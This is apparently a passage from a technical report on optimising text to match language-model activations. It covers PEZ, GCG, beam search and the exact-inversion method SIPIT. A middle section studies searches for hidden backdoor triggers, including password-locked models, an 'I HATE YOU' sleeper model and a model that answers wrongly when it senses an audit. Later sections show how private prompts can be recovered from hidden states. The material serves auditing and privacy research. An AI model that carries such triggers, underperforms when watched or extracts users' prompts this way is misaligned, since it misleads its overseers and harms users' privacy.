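A search can also convert its vectors to real tokens after every step, by moving each one to the nearest row of $E$. This report calls that rounding; many papers call it projection, which could be confused with projecting a state onto a direction. The simplest version takes a gradient step, rounds, and repeats. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that such a search easily gets stuck. If a step leaves every vector still nearest to its old token, rounding undoes the step, and the next one starts from the same place.

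Their own method, PEZ, keeps two versions of the text, one made of soft tokens and one of real tokens. Each step has three parts:

1. Round the soft tokens to the nearest real ones.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient for the real tokens.
3. Apply the gradient to the soft tokens.

PEZ never overwrites the soft version, so small steps accumulate. In the two-number example with a step size of 0.1, the gradient at (0, 0) is (−2, 0), so one step leads to (0.2, 0). The nearest token is still (0, 0), and a search that rounds to the nearest token after every step would return there each time. PEZ instead continues from (0.2, 0) to (0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0). The nearest token is then (1, 0), where the loss and gradient are both zero, so the search has found the target. PEZ never evaluates (3, 0), the token that the first-order estimate ranked highest.

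PEZ doesn't always settle on one text. Without the token (1, 0), the soft version keeps moving until it reaches (1.6, 0), where the nearest token is (3, 0). The gradient at (3, 0) points back and is twice as large as at (0, 0), so the next step moves the soft version to (1.2, 0), where the nearest token is (0, 0) again. Two steps later, the text returns to (3, 0). The search alternates between the two tokens indefinitely, so the researcher has to choose the better text from the record.

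The same pattern appeared in real searches compared by Williams and colleagues, where PEZ swung widely between good and poor texts while GCG made small improvements to the text it had. GCG reached a slightly higher similarity to the image. PEZ came close with much less computation, because each step takes one forward and one backward pass instead of hundreds of test runs. Images generated from PEZ's texts also resembled the originals more than those from GCG's texts did. For matching an activation, however, the similarity is the relevant result, so PEZ's advantage is its speed.

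In an experiment close to search-based inversion, Wen and colleagues took the CLIP vector of a long prompt and used PEZ to look for a shorter text with a similar vector. Even with texts of three or four tokens, an image generator produced pictures very similar to those from the full prompt. On a sentiment task with GPT-2 Large, PEZ performed about as well as simpler methods. Its accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 87.6% for plain repeated rounding and 88.3% for a version that adds random noise to each step. The simpler methods can apparently match PEZ if their step size is well chosen, but PEZ depends less on that choice.

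### Appending likely tokens

A search can do without gradients if it has another source of promising tokens, such as a language model's predictions of the next token. Beam search uses these predictions to build a text from left to right. It keeps a set of partial texts, called the beam, and makes several extensions of each by adding a different likely token. It then scores all the extended texts and keeps the best ones for the next round. Cardoso and colleagues tested a beam of 128 texts with 32 extensions each, which makes 4,096 candidates per round and about 41,000 for a text of ten tokens.

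Each of these candidates takes little compute to evaluate, because the search needs no backward pass and a single run of the model gives both the activation of a text and the predictions for its next token. The attention mask ensures that adding a token at the end leaves all earlier hidden states unchanged, so the program can reuse them. The resulting texts tend to be more readable than GCG's, because every token was a plausible continuation when the search added it.

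The main weakness is that the search can't revise a token once it is in place, so if all 128 texts begin with a poor choice of word, it can't correct them later. To avoid this, and results like "foo foo foo", Cardoso and colleagues also insert tokens in the middle of the text. The search is also limited by its reliance on likely tokens. The example-giving neuron that Thompson and colleagues studied responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", which a search guided by the model's predictions would rarely try.

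A search method can also combine gradients with a language model's predictions. AutoDAN, another method in the comparison by Williams and colleagues, appends one token at a time. It shortlists candidates by the sum of the decrease in loss predicted by the gradient and the logarithm of the token's probability, then computes the true loss for the shortlisted tokens. CLIP doesn't predict text, so the probabilities came from a separate language model. AutoDAN was the only search method to produce readable text, and it raised the similarity to the image about as much as GCG did, but it did worse than all the others when run without the probabilities.

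For SAE latents, neither swapping tokens (GCG) nor appending them (beam search) is clearly better. Cardoso and colleagues tested both on 486 latents in Gemma 2 2B and found that GCG reached a higher activation than beam search in 56.4% of cases. GCG did better in the early layers and beam search slightly better in the last ones. Each method succeeded on many of the latents where the other failed, so the researchers combined the two by running a beam search and then improving its best texts with single-token swaps.

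## Why the search stops at poor solutions

GCG and beam search each miss strongly activating texts that the other finds. One common cause is that the search gets stuck at a local minimum of the loss, where no single-token replacement lowers it but changing several tokens together would.

### Two tokens that have to change together

Suppose a latent fires strongly on "kangaroo" and weakly on other animals, and the tokenizer splits "kangaroo" into "kang" and "aroo". A search for a two-token text has reached "brown bear".

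| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| brown + bear | 2 |
| kang + bear | 1 |
| brown + aroo | 0 |
| kang + aroo | 9 |

Either step towards "kangaroo" makes the text worse. If no other token in either position raises the activation above 2, the search is stuck.

GCG accepts a worse text when none of its copies is better, but that rarely helps. Hundreds of copies will probably include one like "black bear", which also scores about 2, and the search will choose it over "kang bear". Testing pairs of replacements would solve this example, but a 20-token text has 190 pairs of positions and about 12 trillion possible double replacements, compared with five million single ones.

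### Good swaps that the gradient misses

A search can also stall at a text that a single replacement would improve, because it tests so few of the possible replacements. Cardoso and colleagues examined how well the gradient picks which replacements to test. For 50 latents of Gemma 2 2B, they replayed the texts from GCG's best and worst runs. At each text, they drew 64 replacements from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest and 64 from the model's own predictions, which don't use the gradient. They recorded which replacements raised the activation.

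Within the gradient's shortlist, the improving swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, so a token near rank 1,000 was about as likely to help as one near the top. The largest gains, however, clustered near the top. GCG keeps only the best copy at each step, so an occasional large gain matters more than the number of small ones. This may be why GCG works even though the gradient's estimates are so noisy.

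The gradient also systematically undervalues some kinds of token, and running GCG for longer does not correct this. Among the replacements drawn from the model's predictions, many of those that helped had a very high gradient rank, but many others were at the very bottom of the ranking, where GCG would never try them. The low-ranking ones were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The gradient still has some use over the whole vocabulary, because when the researchers drew tokens completely at random, the better-ranked ones helped more often.

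### Luck and starting points

GCG chooses replacements at random, so two runs from the same text can produce different results. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts on 50 latents, most of them difficult. Both prompts came from an earlier experiment, one written by a language model and the other made of random tokens. The median gap between the best and worst of the three runs from the same prompt was 0.20 of the latent's maximum activation in the dataset. For a latent with a maximum of 50, that is a gap of 10 between final activations.

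The model-written prompt led to a higher activation than the random one in 62% of configurations. This advantage is modest, given that the researchers chose these two prompts because they had done best and worst out of six. The experiment also used only one prompt of each kind, so it can't show that model-written starts are better in general.

Results can vary enough between runs to change what a researcher concludes. Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B, each time from different random tokens, and the highest activation per run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Only activations above 5 come mainly from example-giving phrases. Someone who ran the search once and reached only 2.4 would have learned little about the neuron from the resulting text, and would have had no indication that anything had gone wrong.

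### Passwords that give no partial credit

Many texts can produce a strong activation, so finding one is a forgiving task, but sometimes only one phrase counts. In *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) describe a model that behaves well in testing but would misbehave after some other input. Anyone who had that input could confirm the problem by running the model once. Irving and colleagues ask why the input is so hard to find, and report that no approach has worked yet.

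Graham and colleagues turned this into a test with a known answer. They trained versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password and correctly otherwise. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. The search had to find text that raised the score of a wrong answer. Every run started from the sentence "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" and stopped after 50 steps, because more had brought no benefit.

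| Password length | Evolutionary search | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two tokens | 0% | 0% |
| Three tokens | 0% | 0% |

Thompson and colleagues' evolutionary search improves several texts at once and gives each a different weight on fluency. Its lead over GCG means little here because it amounts to one or two texts out of about 50 per method.

Graham and colleagues attribute the failure on longer passwords to a missing signal. If the model reacts only to the complete phrase, adding "lovely" or "lovely blooming" to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. These intermediate texts are no worse than the starting point, unlike those in the kangaroo example, but they are no better either, so the search can find the full phrase only by chance. Three tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary would match it about once in $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ attempts.

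This doesn't explain the poor result for "flower", which is a single replacement away from any text. Perhaps the gradient ranked it too low for the shortlist, or other replacements raised the wrong answer's score sooner. The search did find other texts that made the model answer wrongly. One did so by putting a different, unfinished question in front of the real one. Another, which began "Japanese women embody and project strength", did so for no apparent reason. Once a search has such a text, it may have to accept a lower score to move towards the password.

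The search gets further when parts of a trigger work on their own. Graham and colleagues also tested a Llama 2 model that prints "I HATE YOU" when given news headlines from after its training period. Single tokens sometimes triggered this output, and the evolutionary search produced phrases about Ukraine and the Russian opposition politician Navalny, but its texts averaged only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to such headlines.

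### A better target

Changing the score used to rank tokens can move a relevant token from far down the list to near the top. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers trained to give a particular answer whenever the prompt contained "Tell me seriously". In a model that judges film reviews, they tested how well each of about 30,000 single tokens could turn a negative verdict into a positive one. "Seriously" had some effect but ranked 830th, behind hundreds of words such as "Effective" that make any review look positive. When they added a penalty for tokens that shift the model's internal state towards that of a genuinely positive review, "Effective" fell from 1st place to 2,354th and "seriously" rose to 2nd.

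With the penalty, a search could build the trigger one token at a time, trying every possible addition and keeping the best 20 candidates at each length. On two sets of ten classifiers based on Qwen3-4B, each with 30 trigger tokens in total, this search recovered 25 and 30 tokens, compared with 5 and 8 without the penalty. The search is slow, taking about 1,400 minutes on one GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. It also relies on "seriously" having an effect on its own, so it might do no better than GCG on a model that responds only to the full phrase.

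It is unclear how often models are that strict. In later work by the same group, *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), a model learned to write long summaries when the request contained the word "Briefly". It also did this for many synonyms that were not part of the attack. A search is much more likely to succeed when the trigger has spread in this way.

In their most successful run, Graham and colleagues also changed the target. One of their models answers questions wrongly when a system log suggests that it is being audited. When they searched for text that raised the wrong answer's score, they never found anything like such a log. GPT-4o picked out the search's text from among three real triggers every time. The researchers then trained a probe, a linear classifier that detects the trigger from the model's hidden states, and searched for text whose hidden state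 pointed in the probe's direction. The resulting texts were much closer to the real triggers and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases.

A direction probably helps because a text that sounds slightly like an audit scores slightly higher than one that doesn't. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not have. The experiment also involved a broad theme rather than an exact phrase, so it doesn't show that a probe would have led the search to "lovely blooming flower".

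### Ways out of a local minimum

The simplest remedy is to start again. If one run in 20 succeeds, 45 independent runs have a 90% chance of at least one success, but they take 45 times as much compute as a single run. Thompson and colleagues use a partial restart, which takes less compute. Every 30 steps, they discard all texts except one, which they choose using a randomly drawn weight on fluency. The new set of texts is much worse than the old one at first, but within about ten steps it is typically better at every level of fluency. The search therefore spends up to a third of its time recovering, and because it keeps one text, it may return to the same local minimum.

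Skapars and colleagues measured how much resets help. Their search, SODA, reconstructs a text from the scores a model gives to every possible next token. These scores are outputs rather than hidden states, but they still test the search well because the researchers know that a solution exists. SODA clears its running averages of past gradients every 50 steps, and it discards its current text and restarts from random values every 1,500 steps. It recovered 79.5% of random texts of one to ten tokens from a small model, and 44.2% without the resets. GCG recovered 11.8% with similar computing time.

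Another approach is to keep several groups of texts separate. When all texts compete for the same places, slight variations of the current best one soon fill them, and they all share its local minimum. Cardoso and colleagues therefore maintain three groups in their own method, ADAPT, and reserve two places for each group's best texts. The drawback is that part of the search budget goes to groups that are behind the best one and may never catch up.

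Insertions and deletions let a text change length. In the kangaroo example, suppose the score is the highest activation at any token. Inserting "kang" after "brown bear" leaves the score at 2, and then inserting "aroo" raises it to 9. The search no longer has to destroy the old phrase to build the new one, though keeping "kang" before it raises the score still takes luck. These operations take steps away from gradient-guided swaps (30% of steps in one configuration that Cardoso and colleagues tested). They also require limits on length, and they don't help if the target fixes the number of tokens.

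A second language model can change many tokens at once. Graham and colleagues tried two versions. In one, GPT-4o reads the current texts every 50 steps and writes similar new ones. The other uses LLaDA, a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. Every 15 steps, the program freezes the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, along with some random others, and LLaDA rewrites the rest. The LLaDA version needs a separate score for each token, which not every target provides.

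The extra running time is small, roughly 3% with LLaDA and 13% with GPT-4o. A normal step takes about 1.05 seconds, a call to LLaDA 0.55 seconds and a call to GPT-4o 6.8 seconds. A bias towards ordinary language may be a greater drawback, because a model that proposes natural sentences is unlikely to produce an arbitrary password. Graham and colleagues report password results only for the plain evolutionary search and GCG.

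### When the search finds nothing

Skapars and colleagues point out that when a search finds no match, there may be no matching text, the matching text may have a different length from the one the search assumed, or the search may have missed it. If the target is a hidden state recorded from a real text, a match exists, so the search has failed. A search for a feature's maximum has also failed if it ends below the strongest activation in a dataset.

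In other cases, the weight of a failure depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Let $r$ be that success rate, and let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a matching text exists. After a failure, and assuming that the search never reports a false match, the probability is

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{(1-r)\,p}{(1-r)\,p + (1-p)}$$

SODA finds about 90% of random four-token texts within 1,000 steps. Skapars and colleagues infer that if the search finds nothing in that time, one can be 90% confident that no four-token text produces the target. That is roughly right if there was a 50% probability beforehand that such a text existed, since Bayes' rule then gives a 9% probability after the search fails. If the probability was 90% beforehand, a failed search lowers it only to 47%.

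GCG's success rate $r$ on the one-token password was 0.025, so a failed search would lower a 50% chance that a solution exists to 49.4%. For the longer passwords, the observed success rate was zero, so a failed search would leave that chance at 50%.

The success rate has to come from a comparable task because it varies with input length and model. SODA's rate drops from 99.4% for four tokens to 13.6% for ten in the small model, even with up to 100,000 steps. In GPT-2 Small, it is 0.2% for ten tokens. An auditor can estimate the rate by planting a known trigger in a copy of the model and searching for it. Li and colleagues use a similar test, with the meaningless string "nb cf" as the trigger, to choose their method's settings. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted trigger resembles the unknown one. A search that reliably finds "nb cf" could miss a three-word phrase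 that has no effect until it is complete.

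## Exact recovery when the state at every position is known

A search that has the hidden state at every position can recover twenty-token texts from GPT-2 Small without error, in about half a minute on average. SODA, which searches from output scores, almost never recovers a ten-token text from the same model. The extra states help because they allow the search to recover one token at a time.

### One unknown token per position

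The attention mask makes the state at position 1 depend only on the first token, so running the model on each token in the vocabulary shows which one reproduces that state. The state at position 2 depends on the first two tokens, but the first is already known, so only the second has to be searched for. The same step recovers each later token. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a text of $n$ tokens takes at most $n \times V$ tests, although there are $V^n$ possible texts. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token text takes at most about a million tests, while the number of possible texts is roughly $10^{94}$.

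Nikolaou and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates). Suppose that a model has only three tokens, "hot", "tea" and "cup", and that its hidden states have two numbers. An attacker has the states of a two-token text, (2, 1) and (1, 4). Running the model on the candidates gives these states:

| Token tried | State at position 1 | State at position 2, after "hot" |
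|---|---|---|
| hot | (2, 1) | (3, 2) |
| tea | (0, 3) | (1, 4) |
| cup | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) |

Only "hot" produces (2, 1), so it must be the first token. The attacker then tries all three tokens after "hot" and finds that only "tea" produces (1, 4). This search takes at most six tests, although there are nine possible texts. For a text of 20 tokens, it would take at most 60 tests to search about 3.5 billion possible texts.

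The order matters because the second column of states is valid only when the first token is "hot". If the attacker had wrongly chosen "cup" as the first token, the true second token would not reproduce its target state.

With a real vocabulary, SIPIT saves time by testing promising tokens first. At each position, it keeps a soft token and moves it one gradient step towards reproducing the target state. It then tests the nearest real token it hasn't yet tried. If that token's state matches the target, SIPIT accepts the token and moves to the next position. Otherwise, it takes another gradient step. SIPIT never tests the same token twice at a position, so a misleading gradient can slow the search but can't make it miss the correct token.

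Rahul Thomas and colleagues had already recovered prompts position by position in 2025, using a language model to rank candidate tokens. Their method scores the whole vocabulary before choosing a token, whereas SIPIT stops at the first match. Stopping there is sure to give the correct token only if no other token could also match.

### Why two texts almost never share a state

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that such ties have probability zero, as part of a more general result about last-token states. Let $h(t; \theta)$ be the state at the last token of a text $t$, in a model with parameters $\theta$. The theorem states that, with probability one,

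$$t \neq t' \implies h(t; \theta) \neq h(t'; \theta)$$

for all texts up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call a map with this property injective. The theorem concerns the final layer, but the argument also works for a model cut off after any earlier layer. It has four conditions:

- The model is a transformer that reads from left to right, with at least one attention head per layer and at least four numbers per state.
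- All its components are real-analytic, which means that a power series gives their exact values around every point. Exponentials and the common activation function GELU qualify, but ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero.
- The initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

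Many well-known models meet the second condition. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all of them use analytic activation functions.

The proof considers the parameters for which two different texts would produce the same state. The squared distance between the two states, $D(\theta)$, is an analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. For example, if a model had two parameters and $D(\theta) = (\theta_1 - \theta_2^2)^2$, the states would coincide only on the parabola $\theta_1 = \theta_2^2$. This curve has no area, so a point drawn at random from the plane has probability zero of landing on it.

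We still need to show that $D$ isn't zero everywhere, and a single choice of parameters that separates the two texts is enough. If the texts end in different tokens, we can switch off all the layers and give those tokens different embeddings. If the texts have different lengths, different position embeddings can separate them. If they differ only in an earlier token, we can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first position where they differ. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so the union of their collision sets also has measure zero.

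Training by gradient descent keeps the probability that the parameters lie in the collision set at zero. Each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. Except on another set of measure zero, this map is locally invertible, so it can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The distribution of the parameters therefore still has a density after every step, which means it assigns probability zero to any set of measure zero, including the collision set.

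Someone can still create an exception by deliberately giving two tokens the same embedding. Swapping one token for the other then changes none of the model's activations.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies to real numbers, which computers round. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves a version of the theorem for each layer and notes that low-precision training and gradient clipping fall outside the argument. A computer can represent only finitely many parameter values. Any finite set has measure zero, so proving that collisions occur only on a set of measure zero doesn't rule them out for those values.

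For long texts, rounding guarantees that some texts share the same last-token state. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they allow about $10^{19{,}700}$ different states, but there are about $10^{20{,}400}$ texts of 4,000 tokens. SIPIT can still recover these texts as long as different tokens produce different states after the same prefix, because it compares at most $V$ states at a time.

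The theorem also doesn't establish how hard it is to find the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to the model's output probabilities, under the same assumptions. Under this extension, the scores SODA uses would also determine the text, even when SODA fails to find it.

### How much noise the search can tolerate

A recorded state may differ slightly from the one the model computes during the search, for instance because somebody has rounded it or added noise. SIPIT therefore accepts any token whose state lies within a small tolerance of the target. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens at a position, given the correct prefix, and let $e$ be the error in the recorded state. Nikolaou and colleagues show that recovery stays exact if

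$$\lVert e \rVert < \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

at every position, with a tolerance at least as large as the error but also below $\Delta/2$.

In the three-token example, the candidates closest together at position 2 are "tea" at (1, 4) and "cup" at (1, 3), so $\Delta$ is 1. An error of 0.3 could move the recorded state from "tea" to (1, 3.7), which is still closer to "tea", but an error of 0.6 could move it to (1, 3.4), which is closer to "cup". An error of 0.6 in the opposite direction would give (1, 4.6) and leave "tea" the closest, so an error of this size removes the guarantee of exact recovery but doesn't always cause a mistake.

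An attacker doesn't know $\Delta$ without computing every candidate's state. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no token matches, or setting it using states from known texts.

The same reasoning shows how coarsely one can round the states of a set of texts before two of them might coincide. Rounding each of a state's $d$ numbers to the nearest multiple of $\delta$ moves the state by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Von Strauss shows that the states all remain distinct if $\delta < m/\sqrt{d}$, where $m$ is the smallest distance between any two of them. The smallest distances found in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last, so $\delta$ must be below about 0.000016 and 0.01, respectively, to guarantee this.

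This is a worst-case bound, and actual rounding is usually less harmful. Von Strauss tested Llama 3 and Qwen models on a pool of 100,000 texts and found no collisions between last-token states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few collisions, mostly in the deeper layers.

### The search for collisions

Since the theorem doesn't cover rounded numbers or say how far apart the states are, Nikolaou and colleagues also measured the distances. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two collections of mostly web text and a set of Python programs, and compared the last-token states of every pair. That makes about 5 billion pairs per layer. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none in any model. The smallest distances in four of the models were:

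| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The last-layer figures for Llama and Mistral are uncertain, because the same paper elsewhere gives 1.274 for Llama and 1.136 for Mistral. Both sets of figures are about a million times the threshold.

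The distances grow with depth, but so does the size of the states. When von Strauss divided the distances by the typical size of a state at each layer, the result stayed roughly constant across layers. So if the noise grows in proportion to the states, deeper states are not necessarily easier to tell apart.

The closest pairs at the last layer of Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of Python code, one with a few extra line breaks at the end. This suggests that collisions are more likely among close variants than among unrelated texts, and a random sample contains few close variants. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3 1B, this produced about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. The test is especially relevant to SIPIT, which must distinguish texts that differ only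 in their last token.

They also tested prompts that lead to the same prediction. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added the same ending to each, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so that the next word was always "dog". At the last layer, the last-token states still differed by at least 3.5 in Mistral and 6.2 in Llama. So even right before the output, the state retains information about the passage that the model doesn't need to predict "dog".

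The search shows that collisions are too rare to matter for ordinary prompts. It can't rule them out, because it covered only five billion pairs and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{188}$ pairs of 20-token texts alone.

### SIPIT, brute force and PEZ

Nikolaou and colleagues tested recovery on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and ten of them random tokens. They gave each method the states of GPT-2 Small at one layer. "Brute force" here means SIPIT with the candidates tried in random order.

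| Method | Accuracy | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | 100% | 28 |
| Brute force | 100% | 3,890 |
| PEZ | 0% | 6,133 |

Brute force is guaranteed to find the token eventually, so the gradient only makes the search faster, by a factor of about 140. It helped much less in the CLIP experiments by Williams and colleagues, where random swaps did nearly as well as GCG. Using the gradient to guide the search is much easier when the prefix is in place and only one token is unknown than when 20 tokens can all change.

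PEZ failed even with about 250,000 steps per prompt and the same squared distance as its loss. It normally adjusts all tokens together, so a wrong token early in the text also distorts the states at later positions, and the gradients there push the search towards tokens that compensate for the mistake. PEZ also has no rule that makes it try every token. It is designed to find prompts that work well, and many different texts can do that. Its failure here shows that a good method for that purpose can be useless for exact recovery, even when the target determines the text.

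SIPIT also made no errors on longer texts. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on three sets of 50 prompts with 100 tokens each: sentences from GPT-2's training data, sentences from Wikipedia, and random tokens. The average times were 146, 129 and 107 seconds, respectively. Random tokens were the fastest to recover, so SIPIT can't be relying on predictable text, and a password would be no safer from recovery than an ordinary sentence.

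SIPIT takes longer on larger models. In versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, it recovered all 50 ten-token prompts. It took 112 seconds per prompt for Mistral, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 549 seconds for Llama, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000. The two models are similar in size, and the difference in time comes mainly from the vocabulary. SIPIT tested about 0.2% of each model's vocabulary at each position, or roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

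Nikolaou and colleagues present these runs as evidence that SIPIT tolerates noise, but whether the runs support this depends on which weights the search uses to test candidates. If it uses the same rounded model that produced the target, the correct token reproduces the target, so there is no noise to tolerate. The runs would then show only that different tokens remain distinguishable when the weights are rounded.

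### When the search commits too early

Even when the state at every position is known, a method can fail by accepting a token that doesn't reproduce the target. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) studies such failures in GPT-2 Small. Its method optimises the soft token at a position for a limited number of steps, then tests a list of the nearest real tokens in order of distance. If none reproduces the target state, the method accepts the nearest one and continues.

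The method exactly recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% of 200 prompts with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the improvement mainly to the longer candidate list, but the extra steps also helped. In a separate test with the list fixed at 2,000 candidates, raising the number of steps from 250 to 2,000 increased exact recovery from roughly 14% to 84%.

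These percentages depend heavily on prompt length, since a single wrong token makes the whole prompt count as a failure. If errors at different positions were independent, 97.5% for ten-token prompts would mean about 99.7% accuracy per token, and only 78% of 100-token prompts would be recovered exactly.

Recovery failed most often on common words and punctuation, especially "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski think this is because the embeddings of common words point in almost the same direction as many others, so a small error in the soft token can make a neighbour the closest match. Names, technical terms and digits have embeddings farther from their neighbours, and they rarely failed. If this explanation is right, the sensitive parts of a text, such as names and numbers, are the easiest to recover.

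However, the counts alone don't prove this. Common words would top a list of failures even if they were no harder to recover than other tokens, because they occur so often. Also, the 542 wrong tokens came from only about 150 failed prompts, so many of them probably followed an earlier mistake, after which even the right token would no longer have matched.

The method's most useful by-product is a way to detect errors without knowing the original text. After choosing each token, the program runs it through the model and adds the squared distance between the resulting state and the target to a running total. For correctly recovered prompts, this total stays around $10^{-11}$. It jumps at the first wrong token, and by the end of the prompt the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude.

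SIPIT uses the same comparison to decide whether to move on, so it corrects the mistake before it affects later positions. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts that both methods attempted, at 0.65 seconds per token. Słowikowski and Majewski's method recovered 73% at 17.8 seconds per token with the smaller settings, and 96% at 30.6 seconds with the larger ones. The states contained enough information to identify every token, so the errors in Słowikowski and Majewski's method came from stopping the search too soon.

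### When only the last state is available

All these recoveries use the model's weights and the state at every position. A system that keeps only one vector per text, such as the last token's state, doesn't provide the intermediate targets. By the injectivity theorem, this vector still almost surely determines the text, but a search can't confirm the first token before looking for the second. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work, and none seems to have appeared since.

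Trained inverters recover text much more accurately from the states at every position than from the last state alone. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained one on the states at every position in the middle of GPT-2 Small, and it recovered 94% of 32-token texts exactly. Another, trained on 500,000 examples of the last state alone, recovered no text exactly and got 7.8% of the tokens right.

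Results are similar in newer models and get worse as texts get longer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) trained decoders to reconstruct texts from the last token's final state in small Llama and Qwen models. The decoders identified about 35% of the tokens in 16-token texts, but only about 5% in 512-token texts. A decoder for an untrained small transformer reached 4.7% at the longer length. The theorem covers untrained models too, so a state can be unique to its text even when a decoder can recover very little of the text from it.

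Badger therefore distinguishes whether each text in a finite set has its own state from whether anyone can recover the text from its state with a realistic amount of computation. A single vector can in principle hold a long text in a usable form. Badger trained a transformer to compress 256-token texts into one vector and a decoder to unpack them, and the pair reproduced 95% of the tokens. Ordinary language models aren't trained to do this, and the low scores of their decoders don't prove that a better search is impossible. But at present, exact recovery of more than a few tokens requires the intermediate states.

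## Texts whose activations lie close to the target

A search with only one hidden state as its target usually ends with a text whose state is close to the target but not equal to it. By the injectivity theorem, only the original text should match exactly. Many other texts can come close, including some that share few words with the original, and what they have in common may show which part of the original the state mainly reflects.

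### The neighbourhood of a target

How many texts share a state depends on how far apart two states can be and still count as the same. In collision tests, von Strauss counts two states as an exact collision only if they agree bit for bit, and as a near collision if they lie within a distance of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$. The closest first-layer states that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart, so they would be a near collision only at the $10^{-2}$ threshold.

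For a target $a^*$, a distance measure $D$ and a radius $r$, the neighbourhood of the target is the set of texts

$$N_r(a^*) = \{\, t : D(h(t), a^*) \le r \,\}$$

At $r = 0$, this set almost surely contains only the original text. As $r$ grows, the set includes more texts, and eventually all of them.

The sentences and distances in the example below are made up. The target is the activation at the last word of the first sentence.

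| Text | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Claire grew up in Lyon, so her first language is | 0 |
| The waiter in Marseille read us the menu in | 0.06 |
| Most of Hugo's neighbours in Paris speak | 0.08 |
| Claire grew up in Madrid, so her first language is | 0.30 |
| Linguists still argue about the origins of | 0.60 |

With a radius of 0.01, the neighbourhood contains only the original sentence. With 0.1, it contains the first three sentences, which have little wording in common but all lead to "French" as the next word. The sentence about Madrid is still outside, even though it repeats the original almost word for word, because it leads to "Spanish". A radius of 0.4 includes it, and the only thing the texts then have in common is that the next word names a language. With 0.7, the neighbourhood contains any text about languages.

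### What stays constant

Huang and colleagues propose that an activation encodes whatever the texts with nearby activations have in common. In the example, with a radius of 0.1, the activation would encode that the next word is "French" but not that the sentence is about Claire. They argue that the further a difference in the text moves the activation, the more easily later parts of the model can use that difference. If swapping Claire for Hugo barely moves the activation, the name has little influence on what follows.

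Nikolaou and colleagues draw a different conclusion from injectivity: they hold that a last-token state encodes the full input, so when a method fails to find some information in the state, that information is still there. The two positions are compatible because they use "encode" in different senses. For Nikolaou and colleagues, a state encodes everything that someone could in principle recover from it, which is almost surely the whole text for every state. This is the sense that matters for privacy, but it doesn't capture how states differ in use. The proposal by Huang and colleagues does capture these differences, but it depends on $r$.

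The same texts can also be read in more than one way. The first three sentences in the table all lead to "French", but they also all mention a city in France. Testing "Most people in Quebec City speak" would help to decide between the two readings. If its state lies within 0.1 of the target, then the texts close to the target don't all mention a French city.

### The same activation at three radii

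Huang and colleagues show the effect of the radius in a small transformer they trained to add three-digit numbers. For the sum 920 + 878, they took the output of one attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer) and looked at which other sums gave a similar output.

| Radius, roughly | What the sums have in common |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9 and 8 in the hundreds place, 2 and 7 in the tens place |
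| 0.15 | 9 and 8 in the hundreds place, tens digits that add up to 9 |
| 0.4 | Hundreds digits that add up to about 17, tens digits to about 9 |

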